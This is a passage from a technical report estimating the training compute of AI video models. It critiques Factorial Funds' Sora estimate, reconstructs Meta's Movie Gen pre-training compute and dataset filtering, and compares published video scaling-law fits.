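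For the last step, the firm first assumed that Sora's dataset was 10 to 100 times larger than DiT's. It then lowered the multiplier to between 4 and 10, because DiT had trained on the same images many times and a larger dataset would need less repetition. The low and high totals differ only in this multiplier, so their 2.5-fold range does not account for uncertainty about model size, clip length and compression.

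Factorial Funds calculated that the totals were equivalent to running 4,211 to 10,528 H100s for one month, which it rounded to 4,200 and 10,500. The choice of a month is arbitrary, since a third as many GPUs running for three months would do the same work.

The firm's larger aim was to forecast GPU demand. It argued that generating videos would eventually use far more computation than training, and projected a peak demand of about 720,000 H100s if AI video became common on TikTok and YouTube. However, the firm mistakenly added 8.5 million and 6.5 million minutes of video a day to get 10.7 million instead of 15 million. With the correct sum, the same method gives about 1 million H100s.

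### The conversion to GPUs

Factorial Funds did not state which peak rate it used for training, but its figures imply 989 teraFLOP/s per GPU, which is 1.08×10²⁵ FLOP divided by 4,211 GPUs and by the 2,592,000 seconds in 30 days. This is the H100's dense 16-bit peak, so the estimate assumes every GPU ran at its theoretical maximum for the whole month.

The same figure could come from 50% utilisation of the 1,979 teraFLOP/s sparse peak that NVIDIA advertises, but Factorial Funds' section on generating video makes this unlikely. Factorial Funds estimated that one H100 could generate 5 minutes of video per hour, which also works out to 989 teraFLOP/s, and acknowledged that it was assuming 100% utilisation. It called 50% more realistic and doubled its forecast of GPU demand accordingly, but did not correct its training estimate in the same way.

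Training runs do not reach a GPU's peak dense throughput. ByteDance reported 38% of peak for Seaweed-7B, and 35 to 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large video model. At that utilization, the GPU counts rise as follows (calculated here).

| Utilisation | Low estimate, 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP | High estimate, 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as published | 4,200 H100s for a month | 10,500 H100s for a month |
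| 40% | 10,500 | 26,300 |
| 35% | 12,000 | 30,100 |

The published upper figure of 10,500 thus happens to be a fair hardware estimate for the lower compute total.

### An undercount in the starting point

The 10²¹ FLOP at the start of the calculation is also too low. Peebles and Xie estimated training compute by multiplying the operations in one forward pass by the batch size, the number of steps and a factor of 3 to account for the backward pass. For the model that Factorial Funds used, 524.6 billion operations, 256 images per step and 3 million steps give 1.2×10²¹ FLOP, which the firm rounded down.

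The 524.6 billion figure counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The network has 28 layers of width 1,152 and processes 1,024 tokens per image. About 446 million of its parameters act on every token. At 2 operations each, they account for 913 billion operations per image, and attention adds 135 billion. The total is 1.05 trillion, almost exactly twice the published number (calculated here). Many papers on image networks count this way, which doesn't affect comparisons between networks. But NVIDIA counts the multiplication and the addition separately when it states the speed of its chips, so dividing the published figure by NVIDIA's gives half the correct number of GPUs.

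DiT's training took about 2.4×10²¹ FLOP by the usual convention. Using this figure instead of 10²¹, with the other assumptions unchanged, raises the estimate for Sora to between 2.6×10²⁵ and 6.5×10²⁵ FLOP. That would take 25,000 to 64,000 H100s one month at 40% utilisation.

### Which assumption matters most

A more serious problem is that multiplying by 180 treats a one-minute video as 180 separate pictures. This leaves out most of the compute needed for attention if Sora's attention covers the whole clip.

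At DiT's 1,024 tokens per frame, 180 compressed frames make a sequence of about 184,000 tokens. In a 20-billion-parameter transformer with a plausible shape of 48 layers of width 5,900, attention would account for 84% of the operations on such a clip, compared with 13% in DiT. This would raise the low estimate to 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP, about 20 times the published figure. At 40% utilisation, that much training would occupy about 206,000 H100s for a month. NVIDIA shipped 550,000 H100s in all of 2023, according to a news story about the estimate on Cryptonewz (2024). OpenAI is very unlikely to have used more than a third of them to train one video model, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

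The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the low estimate. The middle column uses Factorial Funds' method and its original starting point. The right-hand column uses the two-term formula from the first section, with attention across the whole clip. Its figures for the other model sizes assume 32 layers of width 3,600 at 5 billion parameters and 48 layers of width 7,200 at 30 billion. All the figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

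| Assumption changed | Factorial Funds' method | With full attention |
|---|---|---|
| None: 20B parameters, 3.1 billion examples, one-minute videos at 512×512 | 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP |
| 5B parameters | 2.7×10²⁴ | 8.1×10²⁵ |
| 30B parameters | 1.6×10²⁵ | 2.7×10²⁶ |
| 768 million examples, as for DiT | 2.7×10²⁴ | 5.3×10²⁵ |
| 7.7 billion examples, the high estimate | 2.7×10²⁵ | 5.3×10²⁶ |
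| 10-second videos | 1.8×10²⁴ | 1.1×10²⁵ |
| 5-second videos | 9.0×10²³ | 4.3×10²⁴ |
| 256×256 resolution | 2.7×10²⁴ | 2.0×10²⁵ |

Clip length affects the estimate most. Shortening clips from one minute to 5 seconds lowers it 12-fold by Factorial Funds' method and about 50-fold with full attention. The tenfold range in the number of examples changes it by a factor of 10 with either method. Parameter count matters less over a realistic range, since going from 5 billion to 30 billion changes the estimate by a factor of 6 at most. Those two values in the table are the sizes of CogVideoX-5B and Meta's Movie Gen, both released later in 2024.

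Starting from the first row with full attention, doubling the clip length multiplies the compute by about 3.7. Doubling the number of examples doubles the compute, and doubling the parameters by widening the layers multiplies it by about 1.5. The ranking therefore does not depend only on the ranges chosen.

The one-minute assumption is also the weakest of the three. OpenAI said Sora could generate videos up to a minute long, but described its training videos only as varying in length. Other developers' training clips were much shorter than a minute. The filtered clips for Stable Video Diffusion averaged about 10.5 seconds, and ByteDance's averaged about 8.

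The volume of footage raises the same doubt. Half of 3.1 billion examples is about 1.5 billion one-minute videos, or 26 million hours, counting repeats. That is 58 times the footage Stability AI kept after filtering, and equal to 36 days of YouTube uploads at the 43 million minutes a day that Factorial Funds cites. OpenAI could have reached this total by repeating a smaller collection, but 10-second clips would require only a sixth as much footage.

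With 10-second clips and full attention, the estimate returns to 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Factorial Funds published. This match does not confirm the estimate, because the shorter clips coincidentally cancel out the missing attention and the undercount in the starting point. Sora may also have limited attention to parts of each clip, as Google's W.A.L.T did, or trained mostly at low resolution, and either would lower the total further. Epoch AI later gave a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for a subsequent version, Sora Turbo, and a hundredfold range also better reflects what outsiders knew about the original.

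Press coverage claimed more than the estimate supported. The Cryptonewz story repeated the figure of 10,500 GPUs and added, citing a chart from Factorial Funds, that training Sora took significantly more compute than training GPT-4. Factorial Funds had compared only the compute needed to generate one output, a minute of video for Sora and 1,000 tokens of text for GPT-4, not the compute used to train the two models.

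### Changing beliefs about scale

According to *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024*, a technical review on yenchenlin.me by a researcher affiliated with NVIDIA, the general view before Sora was that usable video generators were still far off. After Sora, many laboratories began scaling up their data, compute and model sizes in earnest. Factorial Funds expected this scaling to bring rapid progress, and *Sora What*, an early commentary on the forum LessWrong, attributed Sora's results mainly to scale.

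OpenAI encouraged this reading. It reported that Sora often kept track of people and objects when they left the picture, and that scenes stayed consistent as the camera moved through them. It called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale", meaning that nobody had designed the network specifically to produce them. In 2025, *Sora 2 is here* announced a successor, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The announcement again credited the original Sora's object permanence to more pre-training compute, and called that first model "the GPT‑1 moment for video".

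The published evidence for this was thin. OpenAI did not show how much compute it took for each ability to appear, and Sora differed from earlier models in its captions, architecture and handling of video shapes as well as its size. At least one of these other changes made a visible difference by itself. A version trained on videos cropped to squares sometimes generated clips with the subject partly out of view, and training on the original shapes improved the framing. The three samples at increasing compute support the more modest claim that additional training helped within one design.

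Competitors accepted the lesson about scale but, like OpenAI, said little about their own. Google announced Veo in May 2024, and China's Kuaishou and the American company Runway followed in June with Kling and Gen-3 Alpha. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* omits the methods behind Gen-3 because Runway disclosed no technical details, and does the same for Veo 2, the successor Google released that December. The developers are not known to have published a parameter count, GPU count or dataset size for the first version of Veo, Kling or Gen-3, so an estimate like Factorial Funds' would have to assume every input.

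Open projects published the numbers that the companies withheld, though for much smaller models. Open-Sora appeared in March 2024, a month after Sora. *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024) reports that version 1.2 had 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 30 million examples totaling 80,000 hours, using 35,000 H100 GPU-hours. If all the examples were videos, they averaged 9.6 seconds. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the GPU-hours amount to about 5×10²² FLOP (calculated here), which is more than six times the estimate for Phenaki in 2022 but about 1/220 of Factorial Funds' low estimate for Sora.

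## Movie Gen and its published training schedule, October 2024

On October 4, 2024, Meta presented Movie Gen, a family of models that generate video and sound. Meta did not release the weights, but its paper lists the GPUs, training steps and samples for each pre-training stage of the main video model. *Summer-22B* (2026), a technical report on a later video model, ranks the paper among the most detailed public accounts of large-scale video training.

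Movie Gen also matched or beat the leading closed systems when Meta asked raters to compare pairs of videos. Meta reported the share of comparisons Movie Gen won minus the share it lost. For overall quality, this margin was 35 points over Runway's Gen-3, 8 over Sora and 4 over Kling 1.5. The standard deviation across repeated ratings was about 5 points, so the Kling result is a tie and the lead over Sora is modest. The Sora comparison was also less controlled. Meta could use only the videos OpenAI had chosen to publish, so it picked the best of five Movie Gen videos for each prompt to compensate.

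### The network

The main model, Movie Gen Video, is a diffusion transformer with 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 6,144. Meta closely followed the design of its Llama 3 language models. It added a second attention step to each layer to bring in the caption, and an input for the noise level. Meta chose this design partly because the behaviour of large language models was well documented, while it knew of no detailed account of a very large standard diffusion transformer. In a test with 5-billion-parameter models, raters preferred the Llama-like version to the standard one by 19 points for quality and 13 for faithfulness to the prompt.

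The published dimensions are consistent with the parameter count of 30 billion, which excludes the text encoders and the autoencoder. Each layer has about 151 million parameters for attention among video tokens, 151 million for attention to the caption and 302 million in its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Over 48 layers, these add up to 29.0 billion (calculated here).

The autoencoder compresses video by a factor of 8 in time, height and width. The generator then divides each compressed frame into 2×2 patches, each of which becomes one token. The longest training clips have 256 frames, which compress to 32. At 768×768 pixels, each compressed frame has 48×48 tokens, for a total of 73,728 per clip. Clips in other shapes, such as 1024×576, have the same number of pixels and therefore of tokens.

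With the more common 4× compression in time, the same clip would have 147,456 tokens and take 3.2 times as many operations (calculated here). Movie Gen's stronger compression reduces quality. According to the *Movie Gen* paper, the autoencoder can smooth out fine detail, especially in videos with a lot of motion.

A separate 7-billion-parameter upscaler doubles the width and height of the video to reach full HD. Meta split the work this way so that the main model would have fewer tokens to process. Training the 30-billion-parameter model directly on full-length clips at 1920×1080 would have taken nearly 9 times as many operations per clip as training it at 768×768 (this report's calculation).

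### From small images to long clips

Meta trained the model on small images, then on low-resolution video, and finally on video with three times the width and height. The table below combines two high-resolution rows of the published schedule that differ only in learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters.

| Stage | H100s | Samples per step | Steps | Samples seen | Tokens per full-length sample |
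|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 256×256 | 1,536 | 9,216 | 210,000 | 1.94 billion | 256 |
| Clips, 256×256 | 3,072 | 1,536 | 113,000 (printed as 123,000) | 173.6 million | 8,192 |
| Clips, 256×256 | 6,144 | 3,072 | 72,000 | 221.2 million | 8,192 |
| Clips, 768×768 | 6,144 | 1,536 | 30,600 | 47.0 million | 73,728 |
| Clips, 768×768 | 6,144 | 768 | 15,900 | 12.2 million | 73,728 |
| Clips, 768×768 | 4,096 | 512 | 28,000 | 14.6 million | 73,728 |

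The printed figure of 123,000 steps is almost certainly a mistake for 113,000, although it appears in both the schedule and the text of the paper. Meta lists 173.6 million samples, which at 1,536 samples per step is 113,000 steps; 123,000 steps would be 188.9 million samples. The stated total of 185,000 steps for the low-resolution video stage also adds up only with 113,000. If 123,000 were correct, the total compute would rise by less than 1%.

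Meta began with images because video training is much slower. A full-length clip has 32 times as many tokens as an image of the same resolution. When Meta trained on images and video together from the start, the results were significantly worse than with the staged approach after the same number of GPU-hours. Training at low resolution also let Meta use far more examples for the same compute.

The high-resolution stage accounts for 3% of the samples but most of the computation. Meta points out that language model developers usually do the reverse and use most of their training compute on shorter sequences. A language model can learn a lot from short passages, and its developers can lengthen them late in training. Tripling the width and height of a 16-second video multiplies its tokens by 9, though it shows the same footage.

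Meta could have saved compute by ending the high-resolution stage early. The model's error on unseen videos fell quickly over the first 10,000 steps, which used about a fifth of the stage's compute (calculated here). The error then fluctuated, and Meta lowered the learning rate whenever progress stalled. Raters still saw improvement after the first 10,000 steps, preferring the model at 15,600 steps to the one at 10,200 by 16 points, and the one at 19,200 to the one at 15,600 by 14. Later gains were smaller and less certain, at 0.4 points between 26,400 and 37,000 steps and 6 points between 54,000 and 59,000.

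### Working out the compute

The two-term formula from the first section, C ≈ 6NT + 12LdnT, applies to each stage. The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own unless a source is named. They begin with the assumption that every clip has the full 256 frames.

The parameter term is the same at every stage:

6 × 30 billion = 180 billion operations per token

The attention term depends on n, the number of tokens in the sample:

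12 × 48 × 6,144 × n ≈ 3.54 million × n operations per token

For a high-resolution clip, n is 73,728, so attention takes 261 billion operations per token, or 1.45 times the parameter term. For a low-resolution clip it takes 29 billion, about a sixth of the parameter term, and for a small image it takes less than 1 billion. The attention and parameter terms would be equal at about 51,000 tokens.

| Stage | Tokens processed | Parameter term | Attention term | Total | Share of compute |
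|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 256×256 | 0.50 trillion | 0.09×10²⁴ | 0.0004×10²⁴ | 0.09×10²⁴ | 3% |
| Clips, 256×256 | 3.23 trillion | 0.58×10²⁴ | 0.09×10²⁴ | 0.68×10²⁴ | 21% |
| Clips, 768×768 | 5.44 trillion | 0.98×10²⁴ | 1.42×10²⁴ | 2.40×10²⁴ | 76% |
| All stages | 9.17 trillion | 1.65×10²⁴ | 1.51×10²⁴ | 3.16×10²⁴ | 100% |

Movie Gen Video's pre-training therefore took about 3.2×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 400 times the estimate for Google's Phenaki two years earlier and a little under a third of Factorial Funds' low estimate for Sora.

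A high-resolution clip has 9 times as many tokens as a low-resolution one but takes 19 times as many operations, about the same number as 700 of the small images used in the first stage. *Back to Pixels* (2026) gives a similar example, in which removing compression in time from a short Wan2.1 clip made the sequence 3.5 times as long and multiplied the operation count by 5.8.

Attention takes a smaller share of the operations here than in the first section's example based on Seaweed-7B, where it took 3.6 times as many as the parameter term. This is partly because that clip was longer, at about 110,000 tokens, but Movie Gen's larger network also reduces attention's share. Widening a transformer increases its parameters roughly with the square of the width, while attention operations grow only in proportion to the width. At 110,000 tokens, attention in Movie Gen would take 2.2 times as many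 operations as the parameter term.

### How far the total could be off

Some of the clips were shorter than the length used in the calculation. Meta sorted them by duration and gave those of 12 seconds or more 32 compressed frames, those of 8 to 12 seconds 24, and those of 4 to 8 seconds 16. More than half of the training clips lasted 15 to 16 seconds and so had the full 32 frames. If all the others had only 16, the total would fall to 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP.

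The true reduction was probably smaller. Meta reports selecting high-resolution clips of 12 to 16 seconds, which would all have the full number of tokens. If short clips were used only in the low-resolution stage, the total would be at least 3.0×10²⁴ FLOP.

Still images also make the total uncertain. Meta kept using them during the video stages, at a ratio of 1 image to 10 videos, but did not make clear whether the listed samples include them. If they do, about 9% of the samples counted as clips were images, and the total is about 9% too high. If Meta processed the images in addition to the listed samples, at the same ratio, they added less than 1%.

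Some of Movie Gen's parameters, like some of Phenaki's, act only on the caption. The model's dimensions imply that there are about 3.6 billion of these, or 12% of all its parameters. Excluding them would lower the total to about 3.0×10²⁴ FLOP.

If all three corrections were at their largest, the compute would be about 1.9×10²⁴ FLOP. A range of 1.9 to 3.2×10²⁴ FLOP therefore covers the uncertainties in the published pre-training schedule. The upper half is more likely because of the long high-resolution clips.

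The schedule leaves out several other kinds of training:

- **Fine-tuning.** Meta trained several versions on a small set of hand-picked videos and averaged their parameters. It used 512 H100s but did not give the duration. A full month at 38% utilisation would add 5×10²³ FLOP.
- **The upscaler.** It started from an image model and trained on about 400,000 HD videos, in clips of 14 frames. If its shape resembles Seaweed-7B's, one pass over them took about 10²² FLOP. The number of passes and the compute behind the image model are unknown.
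- **Personalisation.** Meta trained another version to generate videos of a particular person, using 4,096 GPUs and 15.4 million samples. At 768×768, that would take up to 2.4×10²³ FLOP, but it produced a separate model.
- **Tests and failed runs.** The 5-billion-parameter models that Meta used to compare designs took roughly 10²² FLOP each, if their image stage also used 256×256 pictures. Meta did not publish a total for its experiments or for any discarded runs.

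Fine-tuning used modest hardware but greatly improved the results. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model to the pre-trained one by 35 points for overall quality, as large a margin as Movie Gen's over Gen-3. Pre-training compute is therefore a good measure of Meta's main investment in the model, but it accounts for only part of the model's quality.

Meta also did some supporting computation outside the training run. It compressed the high-resolution videos with the autoencoder in advance and stored the results, because doing this during training would have slowed each step. It generated the captions with language models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

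### Converting the total to GPU time

The published schedule gives the number of GPUs but not how long they ran, so a time estimate needs an assumed utilisation. ByteDance's 38% for Seaweed-7B is a reasonable choice. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, gives similar figures for language models trained on H100s. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reached 41 to 42%, also on up to 6,144 GPUs, and Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B reached 38 to 43%.

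At 38% of the H100's dense peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, the calculation is:

3.16×10²⁴ ÷ (989×10¹² × 0.38 × 3,600) ≈ 2.3 million H100-hours

The run's total GPU time equals about 16 days on 6,144 GPUs. Meta used that many for only part of the run, so dividing each stage's GPU time by its own GPU count gives a better estimate of the elapsed time.

| Stage | H100-hours | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 256×256, on 1,536 GPUs | 66,000 | 1.8 |
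| Clips, 256×256, on 3,072 GPUs | 220,000 | 3.0 |
| Clips, 256×256, on 6,144 GPUs | 280,000 | 1.9 |
| Clips, 768×768, on 6,144 GPUs | 1,422,000 | 9.6 |
| Clips, 768×768, on 4,096 GPUs | 351,000 | 3.6 |
| All stages | 2,339,000 | 19.9 |

The elapsed time would be about 25 days at 30% utilisation and 15 days at 50%. These figures cover only successful training steps and exclude interruptions, restarts and any gaps between stages. Meta wrote that its compute and time were limited, so the project probably occupied the cluster for longer than these estimates.

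### Epoch AI's two figures

Epoch AI has published two descriptions of Movie Gen's training compute that are hard to reconcile. Its table of notable models since 2010 lists 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP, but its review of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP describes the compute as "reported slightly under" that threshold, which would be about six times the figure in the table.

The entry in *Compute-intensive models* gives the lower figure, 1.65×10²⁴ FLOP, and shows the calculation, which multiplies 6 by the parameters and the tokens at each stage. The three results, 8.94×10²², 5.82×10²³ and 9.79×10²³, match the parameter terms calculated above. The figure therefore omits attention, which would nearly double it.

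The entry uses Epoch AI's shortcut for language models, which leaves out attention compute. The total with attention included is still within the factor of 3 that the entry's "Confident" label allows, but the omission makes the estimate systematically too low.

*VSA* (2025), which proposes a less compute-intensive form of attention for video, and *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) both include attention in their compute estimates.

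Epoch AI gives no calculation for the higher figure of 9×10²⁴ FLOP, which it uses in the review as a reference point for judging whether undisclosed video models passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure could cover the whole project rather than just the main model, but the published details do not support a total that high. Adding the personalised model and a month of fine-tuning to the pre-training estimate gives about 3.9×10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching 9×10²⁴ would take 6,144 H100s about 45 days at 38% utilisation, more than twice the estimated length of the pre-training run.

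"Slightly under" is most likely a loose way of saying that Movie Gen fell below the threshold, not the result of a separate count, since the main model's pre-training used only about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Filtering and the size of the dataset

Meta says the training set contained on the order of 100 million video clips and 1 billion images. In its announcement, Meta (2024) said the data came from "licensed and publicly available datasets" but did not name them. The original videos were between 4 seconds and 2 minutes long and averaged 28 seconds.

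Meta prepared three sets of training videos, each with stricter standards than the last. The low-resolution stage used videos at least 720 pixels wide and high. Meta raised the minimum to 768 pixels for the next stage and later added new videos. The paper gives the share of material left after each of the strictest filters.

| Filter | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| Between 4 and 120 seconds long | 100% |
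| At least 768 pixels wide and high | 25% |
| Width at least equal to height | 7% |
| No prominent on-screen text | 1.94% |
| No borders | 1.87% |
| One clip of 12 to 16 seconds from a single scene | 1.78% |
| Minimum score for visual appeal | 1.57% |
| Neither too little nor too much motion | 1.32% |
| No jittery camera movement | 1.22% |
| No near-duplicates | 1.15% |
| Rebalancing of subjects | 0.94% |

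Three requirements, for resolution, aspect ratio and lack of text, removed 98% of the material. All the later filters together removed about half of what remained. The low acceptance rate therefore mostly reflects the format of the original videos. It cannot be compared directly with the 26% that Stability AI kept for Stable Video Diffusion, because Stability AI counted clips after cutting up longer videos, while Meta started with whole videos.

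The last filter reduced the dominance of common subjects. Meta grouped similar clips and sampled each clip with a probability inversely proportional to the square root of its group's size. A group 100 times as large as another would contribute only 10 times as many clips. Meta also made sure that at least 60% of the videos in the high-resolution set showed people.

The captions averaged 100 words. Meta generated 70% of them with the smaller of its two video captioning models and 30% with the larger. It tested the smaller model against a method that described three still frames and merged the descriptions. Raters preferred the smaller model's captions 67% of the time and the merged ones 15%. Training on the preferred captions raised the generator's faithfulness to prompts by 11 points, mostly because it followed descriptions of motion more closely, but did not improve overall quality.

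The notation O(100M) could mean anything from a few tens of millions of clips to a few hundred million, but Meta's sample count gives a closer estimate for the low-resolution set. Meta stopped that training stage after 395 million samples, which it described as "4+ epochs", or more than four passes over the data. If that means between four and five passes, the set had 79 to 99 million clips, or as few as about 72 million if some of the samples were images.

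The low-resolution set had roughly 190,000 to 440,000 hours of video, since more than half of the clips lasted 15 to 16 seconds and none was shorter than 4 seconds. That is no more than the 444,000 hours Stability AI had kept a year earlier. Much of Movie Gen's large increase in compute over the models of 2022 came from a bigger network and longer sequences, and it did not require an exceptionally large collection of footage.

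The size of the high-resolution set is less certain. Meta again gives O(100M), but the model was trained on only 73.8 million samples at that resolution, which would be less than one pass through 100 million clips or about 2.5 passes through 30 million.

The size of the original pool is even harder to estimate. At an acceptance rate of 0.94%, a set of 30 million to 100 million clips would imply about 3 billion to 11 billion original videos. These figures assume that the percentages apply to the whole set, which is doubtful because the listed filters exclude all portrait videos, yet Meta reports that 20% of its high-resolution set was portrait.

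Epoch AI's database lists Movie Gen's dataset size as 26.6 billion. Epoch AI reached this figure by reading the paper's order-of-magnitude notation as exact counts of 1 billion images and 100 million videos, and by counting each of the 256 frames in a video as another image.

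## Scaling laws fitted to video models, from late 2024

Meta used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train Movie Gen's 30-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens. With the same compute, it could have trained a smaller model on more video or a larger one on less. Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to predict which combination of model size and data gives the lowest error. Starting in late 2024, several teams published scaling laws for video models.

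### Dividing a compute budget

The error here is the quantity that training reduces, which researchers call the loss. It is the average squared difference between the network's estimate of how to remove the noise and the correct answer. The usual formula, which Yin and colleagues adapted from a language-model study known as Chinchilla, is:

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Tᵇ

N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens processed. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. The second term is the error added by the network's finite size, and the third is the error added by limited training. Researchers fit E, A, B, a and b to the results of their training runs.

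If attention is cheap enough to ignore, C ≈ 6NT, so at a fixed budget a network with 1% more parameters can process about 1% fewer tokens. The error is lowest where the benefit of the extra parameters equals the harm from the missing tokens:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Tᵇ

The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)), and the best T in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). When a and b are equal, both exponents are 0.5, and a developer with 100 times as much compute should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens. If the parameter exponent is above 0.5, the best number of parameters grows faster than the best number of tokens, and if it is below 0.5, it grows more slowly.

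Researchers can also estimate the exponents without this formula. They can plot error against compute for networks of several sizes and see which size has the lowest error at each budget. Or they can train several sizes with the same compute, draw a curve through the errors and find its lowest point.

### How Tencent chose 13 billion parameters

*HunyuanVideo* (2024), Tencent's technical report on its open-weight model of the same name, describes scaling experiments on seven transformers with 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters. Tencent first trained them on images at 256-pixel resolution. It then trained each size on video, starting from an image-trained checkpoint that had outperformed the other sizes at the same compute. In the fits below, C is in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations), and the last column was calculated for this report.

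| Training | Best parameters, billions | Best tokens, billions | Effect of 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000548 × C^0.5634 | 0.324 × C^0.4325 | 3.7× parameters, 2.7× tokens |
| Video, after images | 0.0189 × C^0.3618 | 0.0108 × C^0.6289 | 2.3× parameters, 4.3× tokens |

Tencent chose 13 billion parameters after also considering the cost of training and running the model. According to the fits, 13 billion is the best size for 5.8×10²² FLOP of image training, with about 740 billion tokens, or for 7.0×10²² FLOP of video training, with about 920 billion tokens (calculated here). The two fits nearly agree at this size despite their very different exponents, but they diverge at larger budgets.

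The token counts apply only to the first, low-resolution stage of image training and of video training. Tencent left the effect of rising resolution to future work. The test networks took in the caption through separate attention layers and used an older diffusion objective, while the released model processes caption and video tokens together and uses flow matching. Choosing the released model's size from these fits assumes the exponents are the same for both designs.

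### Tuning the batch size and learning rate

Yin and colleagues, some of whom worked at Kuaishou, the company behind Kling, argued that scaling fits for video go wrong when researchers do not retune each run. They focused on the batch size, which is the amount of data behind each update, and the learning rate. They trained networks of 17 million to 260 million parameters on 2 to 12 billion tokens with many combinations of the two settings. From the best runs, they obtained these formulas, with N and T in billions:

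batch size in tokens = 21,797 × T^0.808 × N^0.191

learning rate = 0.0002 × T^−0.045 × N^−0.162

Doubling the training tokens raises the best batch size by 75%. Doubling the parameters raises it by 14% and lowers the best learning rate by 11%. In a search over settings for a network of 1.07 billion parameters, the predicted values gave the lowest error.

They then compared different sizes at five budgets from 3×10¹⁷ to 6×10¹⁸ FLOP. They counted the compute per token as (3/4)N(7 + n/d), where n is the number of tokens in a clip and d the model's width. For a network of their design, this is the two-term formula from the first section in another form. The best size, with N now in single parameters and C in FLOP, was:

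N = 1.5787 × C^0.4146

They also derived the best size from their fitted error formula, which gave 0.8705 × C^0.4294. The two results are close, but the error formula's published exponents, 0.319 for parameters and 0.292 for tokens, give an exponent of about 0.48 when put into the condition above. Including attention would raise it further, so the study's own figures leave the exponent uncertain by at least 0.07.

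As a test, the team trained a network of 720 million parameters with 5.85×10²⁰ FLOP, about 100 times the largest budget in the fit. The error was within 0.15% of the prediction.

The paper's main practical claim is that tuning the batch size and learning rate avoids unnecessarily large models. With the same batch size and learning rate for every run, the best model size appeared to be 0.0130 × C^0.5224, where C is training compute in FLOP. This grows much faster with compute than the tuned estimate. At 10²² FLOP, it gives 4.0 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 billion from the tuned error formula, which matches the paper's claimed 39.9% reduction in size at similar error. The introduction describes this comparison as using Movie Gen's computational resources, but Movie Gen used about 300 times as much compute. The reduction is also a prediction, since the 720-million-parameter test used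 only about a seventeenth of the 10²² FLOP. A developer who already adjusts the batch size for larger runs would probably get a smaller reduction.

### New fits in 2026

In *Chimera*, Ge, Jiang and colleagues at Adobe (2026) instead tuned a small network once, then used rules to adjust each component's settings as the network grew. For the video fits, they trained 30 networks from scratch on low-resolution clips of about 5 seconds, using up to 9.5×10²⁰ FLOP.

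The parameter exponent, estimated in all three ways described above, was 0.564, 0.555 and 0.544 for video and 0.505, 0.481 and 0.516 for images. The optimal model size therefore grows slightly faster with the compute budget for video than for images, whereas Tencent had found a much lower exponent for video than for images.

Differences in design may explain much of the conflict. Tencent measured the benefit of video training in networks already trained on images, and Yin and colleagues also started from an image model, whereas Adobe trained its networks from scratch. The Adobe networks also sent each token through only some of their parameters, and most of their layers used an alternative to full attention that takes less compute, so the exponents fitted to them may not apply to a standard diffusion transformer.

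The Adobe result is also imprecise. When Ge and colleagues repeated the error-formula fit on random subsets of their model sizes, the middle 80% of the video exponents ran from 0.47 to 0.80. This range includes values below 0.5, so this method alone does not establish the direction of the shift. Ge and colleagues treat the fit as confirming the direction, but not the exact amount.

*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the car-parts maker Valeo, tested how well scaling laws for video models extrapolate. The team trained more than 200 networks of 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters to continue a driving video from its first frame, without using text. The best model size again grew with the budget. The team predicted an error of 0.0753 for a model of 9 billion parameters, then trained one and measured an error of 0.0781.

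The prediction was off by 3.6%, but this percentage understates the miss because most of the model's error remains at any model size. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.0828, so the larger model achieved about 63% of the predicted improvement (calculated here). It did so after training on 12 million clips, whereas the prediction assumed about 10 million. The Valeo team attributes the shortfall to the lower learning rate needed to keep the larger run stable.

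In the same study, Besnier and colleagues tested whether repeated footage is as good as new footage. Scaling laws often assume fresh data, and Ge and colleagues made sure that no run went through its data more than once. Besnier and colleagues cut the footage for a 135-million-parameter model from 5,500 hours to 55 but kept the number of training examples at 12.5 million, so the model saw the smaller collection nearly 200 times. The error rose from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They call this much repetition harmless, which is too generous, because the increase is about three-quarters of the reduction they got by going from 63 million to 135 million parameters. Still, the effect was surprisingly small for a hundredfold cut in footage. With only 5.5 hours, the error rose sharply.

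### Movie Gen's budget in the published fits

Putting Movie Gen's pre-training compute into the main formula from Yin and colleagues gives:

1.5787 × (3.16×10²⁴)^0.4146 ≈ 23 billion parameters

This prediction is reasonably close to the 30 billion parameters that Meta used. However, the compute budget is more than 500,000 times the largest in the fit and 5,400 times that of the later test. Over the distance from the fit, changing the exponent by 0.05 roughly doubles or halves the predicted size. The best networks within the fitted range had fewer than 100 million parameters. *Abra* (2026), a study of image models, raises the same concern about an earlier video study whose fits stopped at 250 million parameters.

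The other published fits give very different answers for the same budget (all calculated here).

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Predicted size |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, tuned runs, lowest points | 0.415 | 23B |
| Yin and colleagues, tuned runs, error formula | 0.429 | 29B |
| Yin and colleagues, fixed settings, lowest points | 0.522 | 82B |
| Yin and colleagues, fixed settings, error formula | 0.364 | 8B |
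| *HunyuanVideo*, video | 0.362 | 52B |
| Ge and colleagues, video, error formula | 0.544 | 117B active |

The predictions differ by a factor of five even without the two fits that used fixed settings. The studies in the last two rows report compute figures that closely follow 6NT. Using only Movie Gen's parameter term, 1.65×10²⁴ FLOP, would lower their predictions to 41 billion and 82 billion.

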